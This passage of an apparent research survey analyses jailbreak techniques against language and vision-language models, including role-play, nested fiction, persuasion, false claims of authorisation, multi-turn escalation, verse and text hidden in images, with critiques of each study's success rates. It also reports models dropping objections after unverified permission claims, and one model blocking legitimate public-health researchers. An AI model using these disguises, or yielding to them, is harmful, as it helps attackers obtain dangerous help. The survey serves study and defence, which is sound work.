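| Goal conflict | Adds instructions or aims that work against refusal | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
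| Cognitive overload | Surrounds the request with distractions or breaks it into problems | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads, flatters, threatens or cites an authority | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up false premises or bad examples during the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the spelling, language or medium of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
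| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or says the restrictions are off | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Uses a ready-made trigger that a program found | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" normally means corrupting the data a model learns from. Giarrusso and colleagues use the term for attacks that corrupt the conversation and leave the model unchanged.

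Every family did better than asking directly, but the table does not support a ranking of the seven. The success rates for impersonation and persuasion differ by less than a percentage point. Even the gap between data poisoning, the highest, and encoding, the lowest, is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, and that calculation treats the conversations as independent although each participant held many of them. Participants also chose their own techniques, and some tasks were much easier than others, so a family used often on an easy task would look more effective than it was. The success rate was 48% on one task, which asked participants to get round an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt.

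The results also depend on the model. Encoding may have come last because a 7-billion-parameter model often can't read encoded text. Wei and colleagues found the same problem with GPT‑3.5 Turbo. A stronger model might reverse that result. Minerva's overall rate of 13.6% also can't be used to estimate the rate for larger commercial systems with several layers of guardrails.

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy could help a detector. They gave GPT‑5 the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT‑5 recognised 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it in the instructions. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 that it had previously missed and missed two that it had previously recognised, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It missed 18 both times.

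However, all 91 conversations were successful attacks, with no innocent ones for comparison, so a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%. The long list of attack techniques may have helped GPT‑5 recognise disguises, or it may have made the model more suspicious of everything. The test can't distinguish between these explanations or provide an estimate of false refusals.

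In a second test, GPT‑5 had to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. On average, it identified 22% of the correct technique families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. GPT‑5 could thus often tell that something was wrong without identifying the same technique as the human labellers. Some of the disagreement may arise because the categories overlap.

### Classifying the Grandma jailbreak

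The napalm request to Clyde shows how much the categories overlap. Under the Sapienza scheme, the conversation needs at least two family labels. Playing the grandmother is role-play and the bedtime story is fictional framing, both in the impersonation family, but the appeal to grief belongs to the persuasion family.

Researchers classify the "grandma exploit" in different ways. Zeng and colleagues cite it as an example of emotional appeal. They contrast such persuasion with role-play, which in their view treats the model as a mere follower of instructions. The "grandma" module in garak combines emotional appeal with role-play. In terms of training failures, staying in character competed with refusing, and Clyde's refusal training had probably included few questions about weapons framed as bedtime stories. If that guess about the training is right, the Granada group's "mixed" class would fit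 best.

Among the later versions, the *Rick and Morty* script stays within the impersonation family, while the CAPTCHA in the locket belongs to persuasion and also to encoding and obfuscation, the Sapienza family that includes text placed in pictures. Sorting by harm would separate the napalm recipe from the Windows keys, even though the framing was almost the same. Sorting by access would put every version in the black-box class.

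A taxonomy of disguises therefore has to allow several labels for each conversation, as the Sapienza one does. The labels in its main table add up to 2,457, or 1.8 per conversation. When a conversation that combines role-play with a plea succeeds, it raises the success rates of both families, even if one contributed nothing. Only a controlled comparison, which the locket experiment lacked, could show which part mattered.

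A detector trained on data with only one label per attack could miss other attacks. If the Clyde conversation were labelled only as persuasion, the detector might learn to look for grief and miss role-play without it, such as the film script. If the conversation were labelled only as role-play, the detector might miss appeals to grief that involve no role-play, such as the locket. Several labels would help, but the detector could still learn surface features of known attacks, such as grandmothers and bedtimes, which would be a form of mismatched generalisation. It would then miss attacks that used a new story and flag harmless requests from children's authors.

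A fair test would keep whole families of attack out of the training data and include harmless conversations that use the same framings. Some researchers look for signs of a disguised request in the model's internal activity instead of in the request's wording.

A correct refusal doesn't prove that a model has recognised the disguise. Bisconti and colleagues noticed that the models that resisted their stories rarely pointed out the harmful content inside. Some declined in general terms, which may mean that they reacted to an odd request without understanding what it concealed. A detector that flagged requests merely for being odd would do well on a test made up entirely of attacks, but in ordinary use it would also refuse novelists' harmless requests.

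## Role-play, claimed permission and altered wording

A text-only disguise can place a request within a role or story, give a reason for answering it, or reword it. Each challenges a system's guardrails in a different way. Researchers have tested these disguises on models of very different ages and sizes, and a technique that works on a small model from 2024 may fail on a large one from 2026.

### Roles and fiction

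Prompts that use role-play or fiction often state the harmful request openly. They mainly challenge refusal training, because the model has to follow its own rules while speaking for a character who has none. A safety classifier that checks only the answer is less affected.

The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts are the best-known early example, and *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) counts them among the overt methods. Users posted such prompts on public forums, and *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined prompts shared online rather than ones researchers had invented. *Don't Listen To Me* also sorted existing prompts and compared their strategies, and it introduced a prototype that generated new ones automatically.

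These studies date from the time of GPT‑4 and are now mainly of historical interest.

Jailbreaks that nest one fictional scenario inside another still worked on leading chatbots in early 2025. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described one in its notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In this technique, called "Inception" and reported by David Kuzsmar, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one within it. In the second scenario, the chatbot behaved as though it had no guardrails. Almost the same wording worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle reported the other technique, which involves asking the model how it should not reply, and it worked on all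 of them except Meta AI.

One text that works on eight products suggests a shared weakness more than one company's mistake. The eight are not fully independent, though, because Copilot has used OpenAI's models. CERT published no success rates or numbers of attempts. It rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get instructions on subjects such as weapons and malware.

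The notice is inconsistent about how the companies responded. It says that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the only statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called "Inception" a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture. It names DeepSeek among the affected services but also marks it as "not affected" by that technique. CERT had received no statement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, which makes Grok. These gaps and contradictions make the notice poor evidence of how quickly any company fixed the problem, though it is good evidence that nested fiction worked across the industry.

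The kind of fiction also seems to matter. In November 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reported tests of seven open-weight models, each given 50 prompts for each of five types of attack. The role-play prompts told the model to adopt an unrestricted persona such as DAN, while the hypothetical ones put the request in an imaginary, creative or educational setting. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers counted partly harmful ones as successes. By that measure, hypothetical framing succeeded 53.4% of the time and role-play 14.0%, compared with 8.0% for commands to override the rules and 7.7% for direct requests.

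Mistral‑7B accounts for much of the role-play figure. It gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62% of the role-play prompts, but also to 46% of the direct requests, so its safeguards were weak even without a disguise. The other six models averaged 1.3% for direct requests, 6.0% for role-play and 46.7% for hypothetical framing. One likely reason for the difference is that a demand for an unrestricted persona makes the intent to break the rules obvious, whereas a hypothetical question looks like many innocent ones.

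These percentages probably overstate the harm. The judge rated only 2.6% of all answers as fully harmful, and hypothetical questions tend to elicit general discussion that might count as partly harmful. The judge was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge, Microsoft's Phi‑4, was also one of the seven models tested. All seven were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

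Some of the weakness may be easy to reduce. The researchers added a system prompt that told two of the models to refuse harmful requests regardless of persona or framing, then repeated 20 prompts, half of them role-play and half obscured text. Successful jailbreaks fell from 10 to 2 on Mistral‑7B and from 9 to 1 on Llama‑3.1‑8B. But the scoring method for this test sometimes counted refusals as successes, and the researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the added prompt would make the models refuse.

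### Persuasion and claimed permission

A user can try to persuade the model to grant a harmful request without changing the request itself. The user might cite an expert, flatter the model or build on something it has already agreed to do. A simpler method is to claim that the work is authorised. Both methods make it harder for the model to judge the context. Checking the output may not help with claims of permission, because a program for testing one's own server can be identical to one for attacking someone else's.

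Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured the effect of persuasion by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT‑5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

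Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt relied on | Control | Persuasion | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Respect for an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | An easier request that the model had already granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
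| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | What other people commonly do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The control rates range from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same for every principle. Differences in the wording of the control prompts therefore changed the success rate by up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published for commitment, the control is just the question, and controls for that principle succeeded 47% of the time. If that example is typical, asking outright worked better than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. Persuasive prompts succeeded more often than similar prompts without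 the persuasion, but adding a mention of a famous scientist to a plain question might have lowered the success rate. The researchers also warned against treating their results as a general ranking of the principles.

The 35.3% figure also doesn't show how often these models usually help with drug synthesis. After a pilot, the researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, since it is hard to see what makes a request fail less often if it always fails. A language model rated the answers, and its ratings correlated well with those of two people (about 0.73). The scale measured how specific an answer was, such as whether it included quantities and temperatures, but not whether the chemistry would work.

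The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. In 28,000 conversations with GPT‑4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The models in the 2026 study reasoned in writing before they answered, and this reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, for instance as an attempt to butter them up. That may have made them more resistant. However, the earlier study used an easier request, asking the model to insult the user, so better models alone can't explain why the effect was 39 percentage points in that study and 16 in the 2026 one.

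Meincke and colleagues suspect that models pick up these habits from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments. Training then rewards polite, cooperative answers. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but their account fits the idea of competing objectives.

In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Meincke said people could use basic persuasion techniques to get past a model's protections. Real attackers often seem to need even less. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of chat logs and other files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The files came from computers running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of all skill levels were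 mostly using closed models, which run on their developers' own systems.

Talos found that most of the time, the attackers simply said they were allowed to do the work, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many attackers claimed to own the equipment. Others described the task as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to find and report flaws. Some stored blanket authorisations in files for the tool to read. Talos also saw attackers split risky work across several sessions or describe it in neutral terms.

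In one log, a man running a bulk-email operation asked a model whether the operation was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. He replied that the addresses came from his own former users, and that claim alone led the model to withdraw its objection entirely. The names of the mailing lists suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model explained this away with a theory of its own.

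In another case, a user who claimed to be testing protection for a home network asked for a tool to flood a target with traffic, and the model supplied it. The model objected repeatedly as the real purpose became clearer, but by then the user had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could take part in an attack. Another attacker met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored version.

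The logs show what attackers do outside a laboratory, but they don't provide a success rate. Talos could examine only attackers who left their files exposed, and more careful ones may use subtler methods. It still found the same pattern across models and platforms. Skill also mattered, since novices ended up with crude tools they could hardly improve, while experts built highly effective ones.

### Altered wording

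Rewording changes the text of a request but keeps its goal. It is a clear case of mismatched generalisation, and it makes harmful requests harder for both input classifiers and refusal-trained models to catch. Encoded or deliberately garbled text exploits the same weakness. In the comparison of seven small models, the judge rated 62.3% of the answers to such prompts as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful.

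*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* reports the effect of verse on a much wider range of models, 25 from nine developers. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending with an explicit instruction, and the models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and 15 of the 25 models did so for at least 14. The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8.1% in prose to 43.1%.

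The machine-written poems are better evidence that the wording matters, because each has a prose original for comparison. But the study had no control in which the same model rewrote the prompts as different prose, so some of the increase may come from rewording of any kind. The researchers said they could not tell whether metre, figurative language or the story in each poem was responsible. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and could mark an answer as unsafe just for going along with a harmful request, so the 43.1% may include answers that were of no practical use.

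Rewriting harmful requests as verse raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers slightly less often to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). A model can therefore resist harmful requests in verse, although the study did not measure how many harmless poems these models would refuse.

Zheng and colleagues tested a less conspicuous change of wording, which they call camouflage. They wrote 400 technical design tasks that looked like ordinary engineering problems but had a harmful aim built into the specifications, along with 100 harmless prompts for comparison. They gave the prompts to three small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT‑4o judged that the models fully obeyed 94.25% of the harmful tasks and fully refused the rest.

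That result needs some caution because the three models came from different companies, yet their patterns of compliance were identical. The judge's scores may therefore have depended mostly on the task rather than on the details of each answer. The judge also gave poor safety scores to a harmless story about a robot helping a gardener, apparently because the story contained no technical precautions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their harmful tasks were more technical than the harmless ones, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as intent.

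Whether a model should refuse all 400 tasks is also debatable. One example involves designing a lightweight drone, which seems harmful only if the reader assumes a bad purpose. The compliance score did not measure how often the models helped with such a design but left out features useful only in a weapon.

### Requests spread over several messages

A user can also hide a request by spreading it over a conversation. The user may begin with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, or divide the task into parts that seem harmless when read separately. A check that reads only one message at a time can miss this. The approach also exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In the Wharton experiment, the largest effect came from commitment, a short version of this approach in which the model first granted a related but easier request.

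Cisco has run two large tests of such attacks. One covered eight open-weight models, and IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reported that attacks over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. The highest success rate among these models was 92.78%, for Mistral Large‑2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

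*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) extended the work to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-message attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
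|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang concluded that a model's score on single messages poorly predicts how it will do in a longer conversation. GPT‑5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages but was more than twice as vulnerable over several. Turning on reasoning, which makes a model work through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in longer conversations. Customers using the same model with different settings could therefore face quite different risks.

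The results for Amazon's Nova models show that the two columns don't isolate the effect of persistence. Someone who can send several messages can always start with the one they would have sent in a single-message attack, and stop if it works. Extra messages should therefore not make an attacker less successful on the same set of requests, yet the rate for Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.1% to 7.9%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, most likely in the requests or the tactics. The same differences may have inflated the increases for other models, so the ninefold rise for GPT‑5.4 doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Conley and Chang described their design as comparative, not causal.

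Cisco also chose many of the prompts because they tended to work, and it tested the models without the filters of a finished product. It sells software for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Some of the successes did not involve anything dangerous. Among the single prompts, the most successful types of content were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

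Cisco tested five attack strategies, each carried out over several messages. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20.0%. The choice of model mattered far more than the strategy, and for each strategy, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco's tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a more dangerous subject, biological weapons, became public in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, described a Wall Street Journal report on the tests. Cisco's researchers had obtained information about these weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. The 88% success rate in the article's headline matches the figure for Grok in the May study and probably does not come from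 the biological tests.

"Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a state programme to a laboratory procedure, so the result alone doesn't show how much an attacker would gain. Constantin also reported that Claude had blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. So guardrails on the same subject could fail against a patient attacker and still obstruct people with an urgent, legitimate need.

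### Which disguises still work on newer models

None of these studies tried every disguise on the same models with the same requests, so their success rates can't be used to rank the techniques. The gap between the 94% for camouflage and the 11% for conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 is probably due at least as much to the models as to the disguises.

The single prompt that orders a model to become an unrestricted persona has lost the most effectiveness. Even most of the small models in the November 2026 comparison resisted it. Role-play in general has remained more effective, since it was the most successful of Cisco's strategies in longer conversations with much newer and larger models. A character developed over several messages looks less suspicious than an opening demand for an AI without rules.

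The evidence on altered wording from newer models is mixed. Verse worked very well on some large commercial models in late 2025 and hardly at all on others. Camouflaged engineering tasks had a high success rate only in a test of three small models, and the rate may not be similar on large ones. In Cisco's single-message tests from 2026, soft paraphrase, a mild form of rewording, succeeded 29.2% of the time across the 15 closed models, but that average includes Amazon's Nova models, which did badly on single messages of all kinds.

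Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion raised compliance on commercial models, but they tested each company's smaller, cheaper models rather than its most capable ones. They compared persuasive prompts with matched controls and did not try to find the most effective attack. Their results show that persuasion still influences models that reason before answering, but not that it would be enough to obtain something a developer had worked hard to protect.

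The evidence from recent models is strongest for gradual requests and claims of permission. All 15 models in Cisco's May study, including GPT‑5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to resist some attacks spread over several messages. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑6 Astra, may resist better. The evidence for claims of permission comes from people who used commercial tools to do real harm, though mostly in computer security, where such claims are especially plausible.

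Training a model to resist gradual requests is also difficult, because honest conversations about chemistry or software tend to move from general questions to specific ones too.

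## Requests that combine text and images

Many chatbots accept both images and text, so a user can put part of a request in an image and make the typed part look harmless. A vision-language model takes both and answers in text. Whether it refuses depends partly on how the image is passed to the part of the model that was trained to refuse.

### From pixels to a shared sequence

A language model represents each token of a typed message as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a picture also has to be converted into embeddings before the model can use it. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical vision-language model as a combination of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The language model usually exists before the other parts are added and has already been trained to refuse harmful requests.

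The encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces an embedding for each. The encoder in LLaVA‑1.5, an open-weight model popular with researchers, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into squares 14 pixels wide. This gives a grid of 24 by 24 squares, or 576 embeddings.

These embeddings differ in length and meaning from the ones the language model uses for words, so the connector has to convert them, a step called projection. In the open model MiniGPT‑4, the connector is a single linear layer that computes h = Wv + b, where v is an embedding from the encoder, h is the converted embedding, and the numbers in W and b are set during training.

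The software then puts the translated embeddings in one sequence with those of the typed words. With a 20-token question, LLaVA‑1.5 would receive 596 embeddings and predict its answer from all of them. The model never has to write out what the picture contains, so a filter that reads only typed text can't check the picture's contents. Some other systems first use a separate model to describe the picture in words, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) mention in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*.

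### The apple labelled "iPod"

A harmless demonstration shows how written words can affect an image encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures with descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod". According to Gizmodo, CLIP gave this wrong answer a higher confidence than the right one.

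Some of CLIP's internal units respond to the same idea in several forms. One reacts to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* called misleading the model with written words a typographic attack and pointed out that it needed only pen and paper.

CLIP only classifies pictures and has no refusals to bypass, so the apple example was not a jailbreak. But LLaVA‑1.5 and many other vision-language models use a version of CLIP as their image encoder, so a word in a picture can introduce a subject that the user did not type.

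### Why refusal training on text may not carry over

If a language model learned to refuse only from text examples, a request that arrives as image embeddings may be unlike anything in that training. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, caused by the medium of the request rather than its wording.

Gong and colleagues compared how three open models internally represent harmful and harmless questions on three topics. In LLaVA and MiniGPT‑4, the two kinds of question formed distinct groups when typed but overlapped when presented as images of text. CogVLM did not separate them in either form. The comparison relied on two-dimensional plots of data with thousands of dimensions, so it at best suggests that LLaVA and MiniGPT‑4 distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones less clearly when the text is in an image.

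*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models whose image and text embeddings lay further apart were more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely. The gap appeared during pretraining and persisted through later fine-tuning.

Researchers can identify a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals of typed requests. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe pictures strongly activated this pattern in the models tested, so it did little to distinguish between them.

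Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open-weight models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

They used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses in general. A refusal rate mixes the two. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, the refusal threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a lower c means the model refuses more.

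With text only, Qwen3‑VL‑2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, which gives a threshold of about −0.52. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% of harmful requests and 74.1% of harmless ones, and the threshold fell to −1.25. One version of LLaVA‑1.5 instead refused fewer harmful requests with the blank image, dropping from 61.8% to 29.3%.

The threshold clearly shifted in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank image, while filler text of similar length mostly did not. In one model, the researchers recorded how the image changed the model's internal state and applied the same change to text-only requests. The model then refused 21 more of every 100 requests, which is good evidence that the image itself caused the shift, at least in that model.

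An earlier study of ten open models concluded that refusal depended mainly on the text. The blank-image results contradict that conclusion, though they come from models without input or output filters. A developer who tests refusals only with typed requests may overestimate or underestimate how often the model refuses requests that include images.

### Words, scenes and pixels

An image can convey part of a request through written words, through what it depicts, or through pixel changes that people do not notice. A typographic image prompt uses written words. For example, a pupil might send the school library's chatbot a photograph of a note asking how a novel ends.

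With depicted meaning, the model has to infer part of the request from the objects or scene in the picture. The pupil might send a drawing of the novel's hero and type only "What happens to him?" An image can also combine depicted meaning with written text. In the Bing Chat episode, the image contained the written characters of a CAPTCHA and a misleading scene with a locket.

A program can also calculate small changes to an image's pixels that make a model more likely to give a particular kind of answer. A person looking at the picture would see nothing that resembles the request. These images are the visual counterpart of machine-optimised strings, and this report does not count them as disguised requests.

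The types also differ in the access they require. Liu and colleagues class attacks that use written words or depicted scenes as black-box, because the attacker only needs to send a message. Calculating pixel changes normally requires access to a model's internals, though not necessarily those of the model the attacker wants to jailbreak.

### Early tests of text in images

FigStep was one of the first systematic tests of prompts written as text inside images. Gong and colleagues had GPT‑4 generate 500 questions on ten topics that developers' policies restricted, reviewed the questions and tried them on six open models. They judged the answers by hand and counted a FigStep attack as successful if any of five tries produced a prohibited answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions.

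That average understates the effect on some models and overstates it on others. CogVLM answered 8.2% of the typed questions, mostly because it misunderstood them and looked for the answer in a picture. Without CogVLM, the averages are 81.6% for images and 52.1% for typed questions. Three of the topics were legal, financial and health advice, which the models often gave even when the questions were typed. On the other seven topics, a version of MiniGPT‑4 built on the language model Llama 2 answered 5.1% of the typed questions and 76.9% of those in images, which is much clearer evidence that the images bypassed refusals.

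In a smaller test of 50 questions, LLaVA answered 32% when they were typed and none when they appeared unchanged in an image. FigStep also rephrased the questions and changed what the accompanying message asked the model to do, and with these changes LLaVA answered 92%. It answered 60% when all the same words were typed, so both the wording and the image contributed to the higher rate.

MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that Xin Liu and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, also tests requests that convey part of their meaning through a picture. It has 1,680 questions in 13 categories, with pictures that show the subject, spell it out in words, or do both. Some of the questions draw harmful answers even without a picture. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average rate of harmful answers of 35% on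 five open models before applying any attack. A high score on this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the rate before the attack.

Closed models did much better in 2024. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models, four of them closed, and found that GPT‑4V and Claude 3 refused nearly all malicious requests. Requests written as plain text in images succeeded 71% of the time on the open model InternLM‑XC2 and 80% on LLaVA‑1.5. The LLaVA result is far from the 0% in Gong and colleagues' small test, but differences in the prompts and in how the two teams judged answers may explain much of the gap.

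MultiTrust also compared two open models built on Llama 2. MiniGPT‑4 uses Llama 2 unchanged, while mPLUG‑Owl2 uses a version trained further on pictures and text. MiniGPT‑4 refused 79.5% of the requests written in images and mPLUG‑Owl2 only 14.5%, even though mPLUG‑Owl2 was much better at identifying risks in pictures. The further training may therefore have made the model less likely to refuse, although the two models differ in other ways too. Leaving the language model unchanged did not reliably prevent jailbreaks, since FigStep succeeded on 82.6% of its questions when tested on MiniGPT‑4 with the same language model.

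### The same disguise in text and in pictures

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (May 2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a disguise works better as an image than as text. They tested six models released in 2025 and 2026 on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. Three language models rated each answer, and only clear, usable help counted as a success. When no rating had a majority, the researchers used the lowest one.

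One comparison put requests into a code, either in writing or in pictures. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given five tries at each request, at least one try worked for 40.9% of requests in the picture version and 10.7% in the written version. With one try, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

| Model | Text, one try | Image, one try | Text, best of five | Image, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 40.9% |
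| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3‑VL‑235B | 70.4% | 62.9% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3‑VL‑32B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The best-of-five rates for text and images differ by less than nine percentage points for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, and two of the other five models did slightly worse with text. GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both versions fairly well, while Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen models resisted neither.

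The other disguises gave mixed results. When the researchers implied a harmful subject through its surroundings, pictures succeeded for 45.6% of requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 19.0% for sentences. On Claude Haiku 4.5, sentences worked slightly better. Riddles worked better as text than as images on all five models that received both versions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded for 39.6% of requests as text and 13.8% as images.

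Azulay and colleagues attribute the riddle result to the ambiguity of pictures, which the models misunderstood more often than text. An attack's success therefore depends on whether the model can interpret the disguise as well as on whether it refuses. Some attacks that failed may succeed as models get better at reading images. The researchers concluded that safety training on text does not automatically extend to pictures. Their results support this for particular models and disguises, but do not show that pictures are generally more effective than text.

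They also tried older attacks on the same models. With five tries, FigStep succeeded for 45.9% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the picture code did, but for only 3.8% on GPT‑5.2. The MM-SafetyBench images succeeded for at most 11.5% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for 60.8% on Qwen3‑VL‑32B. A picture attack from 2023 can still work on a recent model, but its success on one model is a poor predictor of its success on another.

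### Which property of the image matters

An attack image usually differs from an ordinary one in several ways, so a high success rate does not show which difference made the attack work. In October 2026, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*. They tested images from four published families of attack on five models, using 313 harmful requests. In the controlled comparisons, they kept the harmful instruction identical and changed only the image.

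The first experiment tested whether the image contributed at all. GPT‑4o gave a harmful answer to 1.3% of the requests when they were sent alone, to none when they came with a harmless, unrelated picture, and to 28.4% when they came with images from one of the attack families. A rate of 1.3% is only about four requests, which left almost no room for a decrease, even if the harmless picture mattered as the blank-image study might suggest.

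The researchers then measured four properties: how many separate regions the image had, how much fine detail it contained, whether its parts were photographs or AI-generated, and how closely the image related to the request. They attributed a difference to a property only if no other measured property changed. They argue that MM-SafetyBench cannot support such a conclusion because its images vary in several respects at once.

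Only one result met this standard. The researchers shuffled a set of generated scenes so that each request came with a scene meant for another. On Qwen3‑VL‑8B, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. The other four models showed no clear effect, though the test could have missed one smaller than about 6 to 10 points.

Even that result is uncertain, because automated judges disagreed by around 10 percentage points on these answers, almost as much as the effect itself. Adding more distinct regions made no detectable difference, but a difference in padding and borders, which was not among the four properties, was associated with a 19-point gap on Gemma 3 4B. Details that nobody set out to study may therefore affect published success rates more than the property an attack is supposed to exploit.

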